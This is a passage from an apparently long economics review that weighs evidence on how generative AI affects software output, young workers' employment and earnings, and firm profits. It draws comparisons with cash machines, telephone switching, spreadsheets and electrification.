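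An official target gives people a reason to split one change into two. The developers do not seem to have done this, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Without records of the underlying problems, nobody can tell whether the bug fixes corrected old errors or new ones that AI introduced.

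Reviewing became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same author.

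The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but reversals measure only obvious failures. Code can contain a security flaw or be hard to maintain for years without anyone reversing it.

If volume tripled and output per developer doubled, the number of people submitting code must have risen by about half. Some of the additional people were probably managers who had started programming again, since managers had the largest proportional gain. The company found enough extra work for its developers that doubling their output did not halve their number. But it was growing and had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, where AI helped far more than on older code, so other employers may respond differently.

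### From code to software that people use

More code changes are valuable only if they lead to better or cheaper software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through several stages of production. The smallest units are lines and files. Developers save related changes together as a commit, combine commits into pull requests, and eventually publish a numbered version of the software, called a release.

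Researchers compared developers who adopted AI with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier, before the newer tools had spread. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the person; and agents that complete assignments alone. Together, these tools raised commits by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

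Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines work from the stage before with human effort. On their estimates, the output of a stage is

(0.75 × *x*⁻³ + 0.25 × *h*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *x* is the work arriving from the previous stage and *h* is the human effort at this one, both as multiples of their level before AI. The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the time needed to check and assemble it. If human effort stays the same, even an unlimited supply of code raises output at the next stage by only 59%.

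The third column of this table comes from applying the formula repeatedly to the measured increase in lines of code from autocomplete. All the figures are multiples of output before adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, from the formula | All three kinds of tool, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.28 | 3.28 (starting value) | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.51 | 1.54 | 3.9 |
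| Commits | 1.36 | 1.30 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.11 | 1.19 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.3 |

The fit is good, but Demirer and colleagues chose the two parameters to match these same five results. The formula also underestimates the increase in pull requests when they apply it to agents. They take this as a sign that agents help with later stages as well as with writing code. If so, the bottleneck could move closer to the final product as the tools improve.

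Part of the apparent loss comes from what the measures count. AI tends to write long-winded code, so the 17-fold increase in lines exaggerates the initial gain. A release counts once however many new features it contains, so if developers put more into each release, useful output rose by more than 30%. The agents that work alone could not publish releases themselves, so the release total includes no separate effect from them.

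The comparison is not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt AI just as they begin a busy period. Demirer and colleagues tested for this possibility by studying tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a tool for packaging software, raised them by about 23%. Even if all of the Docker effect reflected busy periods, the 109% gain from agents that work alongside people would still be large. The gain in releases is less certain, because it was about 29% for users of Claude Code but close to zero for users of two other agents.

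Monthly releases of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 to 13,000 a month, and new Android apps recovered from 42,000 to about 60,000 after years of decline. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the three app stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

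Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may be slow to find the good ones. People also have limited time for apps, so a new one often replaces another, and total use can stay flat even if they prefer the replacement. Demirer and colleagues consider that unlikely because more of the new apps fail to find even a small audience. Their measure would still leave out the value of an app built for a family or a sports club. It also excludes the software that companies build for their own use, a large part of what programmers produce.

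### Why the software estimates disagree

The studies of software differ on who gains. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, examined 30 million commits by 160,000 developers and estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. They attribute only a 3.6% rise in online code contributions to AI, nearly all of it among experienced programmers. Gains were similar at most levels of seniority in the study by He and colleagues, while Demirer and colleagues found the largest percentage gains among the least active developers. Less active developers are not necessarily less experienced, and a person who made one commit a week can double that much more easily than a person who made 20.

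The two studies also differ on why gains grow over time. He and colleagues found that output rose with accumulated use, and that AI users gained no more than developers without AI after a new model was released. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain among early users of Claude Code stayed fairly flat and then jumped when a better model appeared, which they attribute to the model. Neither result is decisive, because He and colleagues had few developers without AI for comparison by the time of the later releases, and the early users in the other study had been practising for months when the new model arrived.

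The difference matters for forecasts. If the gain comes mainly from practice, other firms will have to learn just as slowly. If it comes mainly from better models, firms that adopt late could get most of it at once, and trials of older tools will date quickly.

### Prices and company profits

The company that doubled its pull requests gives a rough idea of how far costs can fall. Suppose one of its engineers costs $15,000 a month. At 21.2 a month, each pull request costs about $708. By April 2026, the company was also spending $856 a month per developer on Claude Code. If AI caused the entire increase to 44.3 pull requests, the cost of each falls by 49%, to $358. If AI raised output only 1.46-fold, the cost falls by 28%, to about $512. As with contract reviews, overheads would make the price of the software fall by less than either percentage.

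None of the studies above recorded what clients pay for translation, freelance writing or legal work. Galdin and Silbert's 5% fall in wages comes from a simulation of lost signals, so it does not measure how AI has changed the price of coding. These studies therefore do not show how far prices have fallen or how strongly clients have responded.

Rice and Guerrini looked for effects on profits in the accounts of listed companies. They used a language model to find companies that described using AI in at least two consecutive quarterly calls with investors, and matched 1,296 of these with similar companies that had not. After ChatGPT's release, adopters' profit margins were about 2 percentage points higher relative to the matched companies, but revenue growth was not significantly different.

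The result for margins is weak because it is significant only at the 10% level and the margins of the two groups had begun to diverge before adoption. Companies may also mention AI to investors when they are restructuring for other reasons. The margin is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, so it leaves out the cost of servers that a company buys and writes off over several years.

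Higher margins would be consistent with companies keeping part of the savings instead of lowering prices. They would not rule out the layoff-trap model, in which profits fall, because a comparison between companies would miss a loss of sales that affected them all.

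## What payroll, register and survey data show

Payroll records, official registers and national surveys cover far more people than any experiment, and they record who gets hired and what they earn. In the United States, comparisons of occupations more and less exposed to AI show a large gap for young workers and a very small one for everyone else. In Denmark, people and workplaces that adopted AI chatbots have fared about the same as those that did not.

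### The missing intercept

Suppose an economy has 200 workers, half of them in occupations exposed to AI. AI cuts employment in those occupations by 5%, from 100 to 95. Three of the five displaced workers find jobs in the other occupations, which grow by 3%, from 100 to 103. A researcher who compares the two groups finds an 8-percentage-point gap in employment growth, but total employment has fallen by only 1%, from 200 to 198.

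The gap is larger because it counts twice each of the three people who moved, once as a loss in one group and once as a gain in the other. A researcher cannot calculate the total from the gap without knowing how many people moved.

| Displaced workers who find jobs in the other group | Exposed employment | Other employment | Gap | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −8% | 0% | 8 points | −4% |
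| 60% | −5% | +3% | 8 points | −1% |
| All | −4% | +4% | 8 points | 0% |

If higher spending also added 2 percentage points to employment growth in each group, the gap would still be 8 points, but total employment in the middle row would rise by 1% instead of falling. The name "missing intercept" comes from regression, where the slope measures how outcomes vary with exposure and the intercept includes whatever is common to everyone.

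Comparing whole local labour markets can recover more of the total. If the 200 workers live in one city, and a similar city has no AI, comparing total employment in the two gives the correct answer of −1%, because the losses and the moves all happen inside the first city. Acemoglu and Restrepo used this method to study industrial robots. It misses effects that spread beyond the local area, a serious problem for knowledge work because a law firm can email a contract review to a client anywhere.

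Modellers using structural models take the missing number from other evidence. If they know that 60% of displaced workers find jobs in the other group, they can calculate the 1% fall from the 8-point gap. They usually estimate that share from how often people changed occupation in the past, and they need further assumptions about spending and prices to include the effects common to both groups.

National accounts and employment totals include every indirect effect, but there is no version of the national economy without AI to compare them with. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 national statistics for signs that AI is causing explosive growth. As of May 2026, seven showed no evidence, three mild evidence and two strong evidence. Total factor productivity growth had stayed at its recent levels. One of the two strong signals was the rise in capital's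 share of income, which began long before generative AI. A 1% change in employment would be very hard to detect in such figures.

### Young workers in American payrolls

The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses ADP's records to follow a fixed set of firms that employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. The paper's August 2026 revision covers January 2021 to June 2026 and sorts occupations into five groups by their 2023 exposure scores.

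Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations.

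The 19% gap is different from the share of young people's jobs that AI eliminated, which depends on how employment would have changed without AI. The two most exposed groups employed 57% of this age group in November 2022. Their decline removed about 6% of the age group's jobs, and growth elsewhere added about 4%, for a net fall of about 2%. If AI caused the entire gap, and the less exposed occupations grew only by taking in people who would otherwise have done exposed work, AI reduced the age group's employment by about 2%. If all these occupations would have grown by 10% without AI, the reduction is about 12%. Because the age group makes up less than a tenth of the workforce, even 12% of its jobs is about 1% of all jobs in the sample.

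Employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. However, a separate study of unemployment claims in California found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.

Base pay has changed little with exposure to AI. Wages may be slow to adjust, as Korinek and colleagues assume in their simulation, or AI may be reducing demand for some workers while making the remaining work more expert. Base pay also excludes bonuses and company shares, which make up a large part of earnings in many exposed occupations.

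Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of how people use Claude to separate automation from augmentation. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automation, and the difference was smaller for older workers. Augmentation was not associated with lower employment among young workers, and it had a small positive association with employment among workers over 40. This is better evidence of task substitution than the exposure gap alone, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates, for example, would reduce hiring mainly where people use AI for automation. But people may use Claude differently from how their employers use AI.

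### Other explanations for the gap

Exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation in the least exposed group. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates, the difference in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed groups falls from 18 percentage points to 9. In a second sample, which includes firms observed since 2021 instead of 2018, the difference falls from 19 points to 6 and is no longer statistically significant.

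If the pandemic damaged students' education, employers may have become less willing to hire graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller estimates, which control for education, would be more accurate. But AI may be particularly good at the formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. Education cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees.

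The choice of November 2022 as a starting point also makes the timing look clearer than it is. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–19 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a return to normal would have ended by late 2022, when relative employment was back at that level. Their argument makes a temporary boom an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a slower change that began before ChatGPT.

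Remote work is one possible explanation, since managers may find it harder to train beginners who are rarely in the office. *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) finds that junior job advertisements in exposed occupations fell much more than senior ones, but the two began to diverge in 2021–22, with no break when ChatGPT appeared. Differences in how suitable occupations were for remote work account for the decline that a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to ChatGPT. In the ADP records, however, controlling for remote work reduces the gap only from 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also applied another team's remote-work method to the ADP records and still found a link with AI exposure, so the disagreement may come from the data, since advertisements and online profiles don't measure employment in the same way as payrolls.

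Another possibility is that young people in exposed occupations happen to work for firms that are struggling for other reasons. To test this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm in the same month. Earlier versions of their paper emphasised the resulting estimate, a relative decline of 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September. In the 2026 revision, the estimates still point towards a decline, but their precision depends on which sizes of firm are included. They also changed more than the simple comparison did when the researchers improved how they match job titles to occupations. The paper now leads with the 19% gap, which requires no statistical model but does not remove the effects of firms' other problems.

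The ADP sample may also exaggerate what happened nationally. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percentage points in ADP's records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, and the survey's confidence interval includes zero. The two sources are close for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They differ most for education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey.

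Some young people may also have found exposed jobs at employers outside the ADP sample, which includes few firms with fewer than ten workers. The payroll comparison would then show a move between employers as a loss of employment.

### Firms that recruit people to install AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) measures adoption instead of exposure. It counts firms as adopters if they had advertised for someone to build generative AI into their operations. The data come from the LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million people at more than 280,000 US firms. By March 2025, 10,433 of the firms had posted such an advertisement. These adopters made up less than 4% of the firms but about 16% of the jobs.

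Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Over the next six quarters, it fell by about 9% at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment showed no break in trend. The decline came from reduced hiring, since juniors at adopters became less likely to leave. Tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' advertisements for junior jobs, which is direct evidence of task substitution. There was little sign that juniors were taking over senior tasks instead.

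The decline started in early 2023, before most firms could have automated much work with generative AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms reduced hiring because they expected to automate these jobs soon. If so, the early decline reflects employers' forecasts as well as AI's abilities, and it may reverse if those forecasts were too optimistic.

Adopters may also have been correcting for earlier overhiring or reacting to higher interest rates. The decline remains when Hosseini and Lichtinger allow for different trends by industry and seniority, and they find no evidence that junior employment at adopters is unusually sensitive to interest rates. The decline begins about two quarters after a firm's first advertisement and reaches 8% after eight quarters.

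Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that none of these checks recovers the missing intercept. If adopters employed 16% of juniors, matching their share of all jobs, a 7.6% fall in junior employment at adopters and a 1.4% rise elsewhere would produce a 9-point gap with no change in the total. Ide's model of lost training predicts this kind of move from adopters to other firms.

### Danish workers and workplaces

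Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, had data on both who used AI and what they earned. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, lawyers, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours. They then compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

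The estimated effects on earnings and hours are close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction through December 2024. Even workers who used chatbots daily or reported large time savings showed no change in earnings or hours. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

The work itself did change. Where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided the software and training, 28% of workers used chatbots every day and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. In workplaces with a chatbot initiative, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% in workplaces without one. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, which helps explain why recorded hours did not fall.

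The 2% limit rules out large average gains or losses among chatbot users, but not modest benefits. If a worker saves 15 minutes in an eight-hour day, or about 3%, and receives a third of that gain in pay, earnings rise by 1%, which the study could not distinguish from zero.

Users were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since chatbots arrived. Those who switched tended to move into better-paid work, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but there were too few of them to affect the average. AI may have helped them qualify for the new work, but ambitious people may also be more likely both to try a chatbot and to look for a better job.

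Humlum and Vestergaard found a decline in early-career employment in Denmark's exposed occupations too. But employment fell no more in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than in other workplaces, and changes in hiring and separations were no different. This seriously challenges the idea that firms are replacing beginners with chatbots, since the declines should then be largest at firms that use chatbots. AI could still have reduced hiring in both groups if employers without chatbots expected to adopt them soon or lost business to competitors who already had.

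### Graduates and total employment in 2026

The Danish data end before AI agents were in wide use, so later evidence might show a larger effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined US unemployment in June, July and August 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. Unemployment in this group is usually almost two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared summer 2026 with the previous four summers.

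Unemployment among young graduates did not jump in 2026, nor did it rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

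Unemployment is a limited measure of how graduates are doing, because a law graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by how exposed their degree subjects are to AI. For the most exposed new graduates, it finds initial declines of 5 percentage points in employment and 13% in earnings, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Neither an unemployment rate nor a count of jobs in one occupation would show these moves, which are an indirect effect. The moves could also hurt the young people without degrees whom Fairlie and Wu used for comparison, if graduates compete for their jobs.

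The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, regularly updates an analysis of the whole workforce based on the same household survey. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the October 2026 update found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. Changes in the mix of occupations had not clearly followed AI's arrival either. These findings are compatible with a serious problem for beginners in some occupations, because the missing jobs in the ADP sample amount to at most about 1% of the total. The household survey also has too few respondents to give precise results for narrow combinations of age and occupation.

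### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Latest data | Comparison | Main result | Indirect effects it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | Young US workers in more and less exposed occupations | 19% gap | Moves to less exposed occupations or to firms outside the sample |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Early 2025 | US firms that recruit people to install AI, and other firms | Junior employment about 9% lower | Hiring of displaced juniors by other firms |
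| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Danish chatbot users and workplaces, and others like them | No effect above 2% on earnings or hours | Falling prices or hiring across a whole occupation |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | Recent US graduates, older graduates and young non-graduates | No significant rise in unemployment | Moves into worse-paid jobs, and losses in the comparison groups |

Studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI can give different answers from studies that compare firms by their adoption of it, even with perfect data. Suppose an occupation has 100 juniors at firms that use AI and 100 at firms that do not. If AI lowers fees throughout the market and every firm cuts its junior staff by 10%, comparing the two kinds of firm shows no effect, while comparing the occupation with an unexposed one shows a 10% fall. If instead the firms with AI cut ten juniors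 and the other firms hire them, comparing firms shows a gap of 20 percentage points, although the occupation still has 200 juniors. Exposure studies can therefore detect responses that spread through an occupation, while adoption studies are better at showing what happens inside the firms that use AI.

Exposure is also an imprecise measure of actual use. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of US workers, finds that exposure scores explain only some of the differences in adoption between occupations. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers use generative AI, so the "exposed" group in a payroll study includes many people who don't use it.

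Differences between the countries probably explain less. Danish employers can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, Danish workers use AI about as much, and early-career employment fell in exposed occupations in both countries. The dates matter more, since the American payroll gap kept growing after the Danish data ended. But dates cannot explain why Hosseini and Lichtinger found a 9% decline by mid-2024, when the Danish workplaces showed none. The two studies define adoption differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger count firms that recruit a specialist to build AI into their operations, and those firms may be planning to automate whole tasks. The Danish study counts workplaces that encourage chatbots, and those workplaces may just want their staff to work faster.

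Results can even change sign depending on the unit of comparison. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, one study of US data through 2024 associates AI exposure with higher employment in an industry. Another finds less hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries within each state, though some of that decline may predate ChatGPT. Both findings could be right, because an industry that sells more at lower prices can add experienced staff while hiring fewer beginners.

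### What a null result can mean

A study may find no change because AI had no effect, because several effects cancelled out, or because the study ended too early. Breaking a total into its parts can help identify offsetting effects. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, as Hosseini and Lichtinger summarise it, found that exposure to AI reduced demand for labour between 2010 and 2023 but that more productive firms expanded employment elsewhere, so the net change was small. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for offsetting effects at workplaces that encouraged chatbots and found no sign of them, since hires, separations and the mix of staff had all stayed the same.

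The Danish result is therefore unlikely to reflect large job losses and gains that offset each other inside those workplaces. People did change how they spent their time, which payroll records alone would have missed. Since tasks were changing before earnings or hours, the most plausible reason for the null result is that the data were collected early, although the result would also fit a technology that makes work easier without ever changing pay very much.

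An early date explains the 2026 results less well, because by then the payroll gap for young workers had been growing for more than three years. Graduate unemployment had still not risen significantly. The earnings losses in the Census Bureau paper suggest that some graduates were taking worse jobs instead of staying unemployed. The effect may also be too small for a household survey to detect, or much of the payroll gap may have causes other than AI. Larger samples that follow the same graduates across employers and occupations could help separate these explanations, but they would still need a comparison group unaffected by AI.

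## What earlier technologies did to employment

Payroll records cover less than four years of generative AI, too short a period to show most indirect effects. Cash machines, telephone switches and spreadsheets each took over a known task decades ago, so researchers can compare the direct effect with the indirect effects that followed.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

US banks installed their first cash machines in the 1970s and added them rapidly from the mid-1990s. The machines paid out cash and took deposits, two of tellers' most common tasks. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, reports that the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, a fall of 35%. But branches with fewer staff cost less to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The total number of teller jobs did not fall, though tellers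 handled less cash and spent more time selling financial services.

Bessen's urban figures imply that new branches restored most but not all of the lost urban jobs, since 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93. Keeping every job would have required 54% more branches, rather than the actual 43%. Banks expanded partly because branches became cheaper, but also because a 1994 law made it easier to open them in other states. Total employment therefore stayed stable because several forces happened to offset one another, and it would have fallen if branch growth had been slightly slower.

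The decline in branches and teller jobs came later. The number of branches peaked at 90,783 in 2009 (Keil and Ongena, 2024, *The demise of branch banking*), and banks then closed them at an unprecedented rate. Teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, and job postings by almost two-thirds, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, last updated in August 2026, counts 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects a further 13% fall by 2035. The Bureau expects online banking to reduce visits to branches, and video kiosks and more capable cash machines to reduce the number of tellers in each branch.

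Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, whereas online banking gave customers less reason to visit them. The two technologies had opposite effects on tellers' jobs, and a list of tellers' tasks would not have shown either effect. At the law firm that reviews contracts, AI that speeds up the reviewers resembles the cash machine, while AI that lets clients check their own contracts is closer to online banking because it removes the reason to hire the firm.

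### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected local calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. AT&T, the largest employer in the United States by 1920, gradually replaced this work with dial telephones and mechanical switches. By 1940, 60% of the telephones in its network had dials.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that adopted mechanical telephone switching at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939. The main sample has 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. This removed nearly 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from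 which AT&T mainly recruited.

Feigenbaum and Gross followed existing telephone operators from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace women who had changed their names on marriage. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched to mechanical dialing were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in cities that had not, after allowing for local trends among similar women. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less.

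A 1933 government report covers 78 displaced operators in two cities in more detail. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back at the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

The next cohort did better. In cities that switched, the share of young women working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. That second estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so employment could still have fallen by as much as the lost operator jobs. The growth of other occupations is better evidence that young women found alternatives. Among those with jobs, the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.5. If the would-be operators had spread across other occupations in proportion to each occupation's size, those increases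 would have been less than 0.1 and 0.2 points, respectively.

Although the employment rate stayed stable, job quality fell somewhat. Secretarial jobs paid about as much as operating a switchboard, but restaurant jobs paid less, and the youngest women were more likely to end up in them.

Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, as when doctors took on stenographers to write up patients' notes. Lower pay may have encouraged this, since the wage data cannot rule out a 10% fall. Cheaper telephone calls did not create the new jobs. Telephone charges usually rose when a city switched to dialling, and Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone. The recovery also depended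 on the local economy, and young women's employment fell after the switch in the cities hit hardest early in the Great Depression.

Nationally, the number of operators in the telephone industry rose from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930 because the network was growing, then fell to 153,000 in 1940. Over the same two decades, the number who were young, white, American-born women fell from about 92,000 to 42,000. Dialling automated the local calls that beginners handled, while long-distance and emergency calls still needed experienced operators. By 1940 the occupation had largely closed to newcomers, even though it had more jobs than in 1920. Current US payroll data show a similar gap between young and experienced workers in exposed occupations.

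### Spreadsheets, bookkeepers and accountants

VisiCalc, the first widely used electronic spreadsheet, went on sale in 1979. When a user changed one figure in a budget, it updated every total that depended on that figure, which previously had to be done by hand. In 2015 the US radio programme Planet Money reported that the country had lost about 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerk jobs since 1980 and gained about 600,000 accountant jobs. Jobs for financial and management analysts grew even faster.

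A likely reason is that cheaper calculation made people want more of it. A manager could ask how profits would change if sales fell by 5% or rents rose by 10%, and somebody had to set up the calculation and interpret the answer. The labour saved was mainly that of clerks, while the extra demand mainly benefited people who could advise on the results. Bessen found that desktop publishing had a similar effect, with fewer typographers and more graphic designers. But the typical designer's wage hardly changed in 30 years, while the best-paid tenth gained much more.

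The spreadsheet figures are weaker evidence than the telephone study because they have no comparison group. Total US employment grew by about half between 1980 and 2015, so the number of accountants would probably have risen even without spreadsheets. Accounting software, new financial regulations and the growth of finance also affected these occupations.

A net gain of 200,000 jobs also doesn't mean that clerks became accountants. Accountants usually need a degree, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists the typical requirement for bookkeeping clerks as some college but no degree. Autor and Thompson's finding of higher wages alongside lower employment suggests that clerks who kept their jobs could benefit. The growth in accounting may have done little to help those who lost theirs.

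### Electric factories

Electrification is the standard example of a technology whose main benefits arrived late. Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports that electric motors still supplied only about a tenth of US factory power in 1904. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) describes how motors reached about half of factory power around 1920 and manufacturing productivity then grew much faster during the 1920s.

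David's explanation is the redesign described earlier, which gave each machine its own motor instead of a shared central shaft. Machines that needed the most power no longer had to stand near the engine, and owners could use lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to rebuild it, so many of the gains came only when firms built new plants.

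This history fits the productivity J-curve, but the delay could be shorter with AI. A law firm can change its software without replacing its building, although it still has to retrain staff and agree on who is responsible for errors. Because the history concerns productivity, it does not show whether the redesigned factories employed more or fewer people than they would have without electricity.

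### New job titles and new firms

Some of the work that replaces lost jobs did not exist before. David Autor and co-authors, whose research Esposito and Zhang summarise, compared lists of job titles from eight decades of US censuses. They estimate that about 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Among professionals, the share was 74%.

These figures show that a forecast based on a fixed list of occupations would have missed most later employment, but not that automation created the new jobs. A new title can also describe fairly old work. The timing is uncertain too. In the data from Autor and co-authors, titles added during the previous decade accounted for 3.8% of employment in 1990 and 11.4% in 2000. The economist Jeffrey Lin, using different lists, found that the share fell from 8.2% to 4.4% over the same period.

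Esposito and Zhang also looked at which firms provided the jobs as computers spread. Firms founded in 1978 or later employed 2.6 million people in 1978 and 45.7 million in 1998, when they accounted for 42% of US payroll jobs. Employment at older firms fell by 5.7 million over the same period. A study that followed only the older firms would have found a decline, even though total employment rose by 37 million.

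However, older firms close or shrink and new ones replace them even without a major new technology. To look for a link with automation, Esposito and Zhang measured the exposure of 84 industries by how closely automation patents matched the work their employees did. By 1982, employment at older firms had fallen further in the more exposed industries. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with a loss of about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment, a fairly precise estimate.

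By 1998, the estimated loss at older firms had grown to 9.4%, and newer firms had added 5.9%, but neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Weighting industries equally rather than by size turns the estimated loss at older firms into a gain. The early losses may also partly reflect the recession of the early 1980s. The claim that new firms later made up for the losses from automation is therefore plausible, but this comparison does not establish it well.

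Both researchers work at micro1, a company that recruits human experts to help train AI models, and Esposito also has a post at Northeastern University. The company has a commercial interest in the idea that AI creates work for people. The job counts by firm age come from public Census data, which other researchers can check.

### Why the speed of AI's gains matters

Esposito and Zhang built a model to explain why job losses might appear before new jobs. Suppose AI lets a firm serve its 100 clients with 95 hours of work instead of 100. It can cut five hours immediately, but it may need years to find enough new clients to fill those hours again. New products also take time to create jobs, because founders have to develop them and find customers before hiring many people.

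In the main simulation, AI becomes 50% more efficient in its use of computing power, and starting a new project takes less effort. Sales of existing products move about a fifth of the way toward their desired level each year. The table shows how paid hours across the economy respond.

| AI's efficiency gain | Growth of existing products | Largest fall in hours | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|---|
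| Sudden | Gradual | 4.6% | 3 |
| Sudden | None | 4.5% | 11 |
| Spread over seven years | Gradual | 0.23% | 7 |
| Spread over seven years | None | 0.59% | 11 |

If sales of existing products could expand immediately, even a sudden gain would cut hours by only 0.07%. The lost hours therefore come mostly from AI improving faster than firms can increase sales. When the same gain arrives over seven years, growing sales and new products offset nearly all the lost hours as they occur.

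After 15 years, hours are about 0.3% higher than at the start in both cases with gradual growth. But if people respond to higher incomes by choosing more leisure, hours stay about 0.5% lower, even though people can afford to consume more.

The model probably understates the harm of a sudden change. In it, wages adjust freely, so real wages drop by 9% at once and anyone willing to work at the new wage can do so. If employers were slow to cut pay, hours would probably fall further and some people would become unemployed. Esposito and Zhang also assumed the pace at which products expand rather than estimating it from data, and they chose the size of the AI improvement as a scenario.

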